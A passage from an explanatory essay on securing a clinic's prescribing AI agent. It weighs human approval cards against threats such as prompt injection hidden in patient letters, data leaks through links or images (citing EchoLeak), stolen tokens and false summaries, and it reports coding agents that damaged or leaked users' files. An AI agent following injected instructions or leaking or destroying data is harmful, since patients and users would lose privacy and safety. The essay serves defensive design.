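| The agent reads more of the chart than it needs | No card appears | A token for one patient and a few resource types |
| Prompts carry patient data to the model provider | No card appears | Minimal prompts and zero retention |
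| A thief uses a stolen token | Stops writes, but only if tied to the exact write; does nothing about reads | Short-lived tokens and limits on chart access |
| A link or image in an answer leaks data | No card appears | Plain text and blocked images |
| The doctor acts on a false summary | Depends on the reviewer, who must notice a result that contradicts it | Backend rules that use the original results |
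| The agent omits an order | No card appears for the missing order; another card may show the gap, which the reviewer must notice | A checklist for each common task |
| Harmless steps add up to harm | Depends on the reviewer, who needs to see the history | Limits on the total change over time |
| The card truthfully shows a wrong dose | Depends on the reviewer | Dose limits at the backend |
| Somebody alters the log | No card appears | A log that the agent's token cannot change |
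| The provider has an outage | No card appears | A way to work without the agent |

A better approval card would not help with five of the ten threats, because no card appears. EchoLeak belongs in this group because Copilot leaked data while answering a question.

A better approval card does the most to reduce the threat of a stolen token. A thief can bypass an ordinary card, but not a backend that requires an approval with a matching hash. This protection doesn't depend on the doctor's attention, so it is more reliable than any feature of the card's layout.

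In the remaining four rows, the result depends on what the reviewer notices. The wrong dose is the easiest to catch because she can compare it with her own request. A false summary is harder to catch because it affects what she requests. She may also act on the summary without the agent, for example by telling the patient over the phone to keep taking a potassium supplement, and then no card appears.

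### Can approval stand in for a missing safeguard?

Some respected guidance gives human approval a larger role than this table suggests. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". The lisinopril agent has all three, since it reads letters, opens charts, and writes prescriptions and messages. On a quick reading, an approval card would satisfy the rule.

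A good argument supports this position. The doctor knows what she asked for, the agent's task is narrow, and an attacker would have to deceive both the model and her. Removing one of the properties instead would make the agent less useful to the clinic. An agent that cannot read letters may miss a warning, and one that cannot write saves the doctor less time.

Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of security risks "deterministically". That is true when developers remove a property. For example, a model without a tool for sending messages cannot send one, whatever a letter contains. When approval replaces such a restriction, the reduction depends on a person, and measured catch rates for people are as low as about 5%. Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. It also says that the rule does not cover the agent's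 own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

The third property also covers more than an approval card usually does. It includes any communication with the outside, even the browser loading an image from a stranger's server. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, a person confirms bookings and payments, but software also restricts which web addresses the assistant can visit. A clinic that added a card for prescriptions but still let the browser load outside images would not really have satisfied the rule.

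The clinic can do better by splitting the lisinopril task into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the whole chart, including letters, and gives the doctor a plain-text summary. This session has no write tools and no way to send data out, so it has only properties A and B. The second session starts with an empty conversation, the doctor's typed request and coded results from the laboratory. It can propose the prescription and the message but receives no letters, so it has only B and C. A malicious instruction in a letter cannot reach the session that writes. However, it can still distort the summary that the doctor reads before the second session, and she has to type her request again. The card then serves mainly to catch ordinary mistakes, which is a more reasonable use of it.

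Critics of approval also have to say what should replace it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report that current products offer poor alternatives. They reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated reviews they could neither inspect nor control. A clinic that turned off its cards and relied on such a review would replace a weak check with one it couldn't inspect.

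Another option is to let the agent work freely on a copy and have a person review the result. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, leaked or endangered users' files. They found that approval prompts show a command but not its effects on the files. Their system, YoloFS, holds back every change until the user accepts it. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review.

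The clinic could treat a whole visit this way, with the agent drafting the prescription, the blood test and the message for the doctor to review together. She could then see that a test was missing or that the message gave a different dose from the prescription. But holding back changes protects only what is still inside the system. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew whether the user could recover from the harm, full recovery was impossible in 40% of cases. Some effects are inherently irreversible, such as leaking a password or sending a patient's chart to a stranger's server.

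### What approval does well

Catch rates don't fully capture the reasons to keep a card. The first is that a prescription needs a person who answers for it, and the approval records who that is and what she saw. If the patient becomes ill, the clinic can ask the doctor why she chose 20 mg, and she can explain or correct her decision. This is fair only if the card gave her a real chance to notice the problem. Blaming her for a potassium result that the software never showed her would not make the patient any safer.

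The doctor reviewing the card may also know things that are not in the chart. The patient may have said ten minutes earlier that she is trying to become pregnant. Lisinopril can seriously harm a fetus, so the doctor would reject the card even though the potassium, the dose and the request were all in order. No backend rule could have caught the problem, because nobody had entered her plans yet. The doctor may also know that the patient has been skipping her tablets, in which case a higher dose is the wrong treatment for her high blood pressure.

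The third benefit is delay. A pause is a small burden for rare actions with grave consequences, such as starting a strong opioid or stopping a drug that prevents strokes. For these, the clinic can require more than a click. The doctor might have to type the new dose herself, which makes her compare it with what she intended, or a pharmacist might also have to approve the order. Doctors could tolerate one or two such interruptions a day, but not twenty.

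The clinic then has to decide which actions need this treatment, and it should not let the software infer that from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A doctor who has approved 50 lisinopril changes in a row may trust the agent, or she may have stopped reading. If the agent service stopped asking for approval after such a run, it would remove the check for the doctors who were already paying the least attention.
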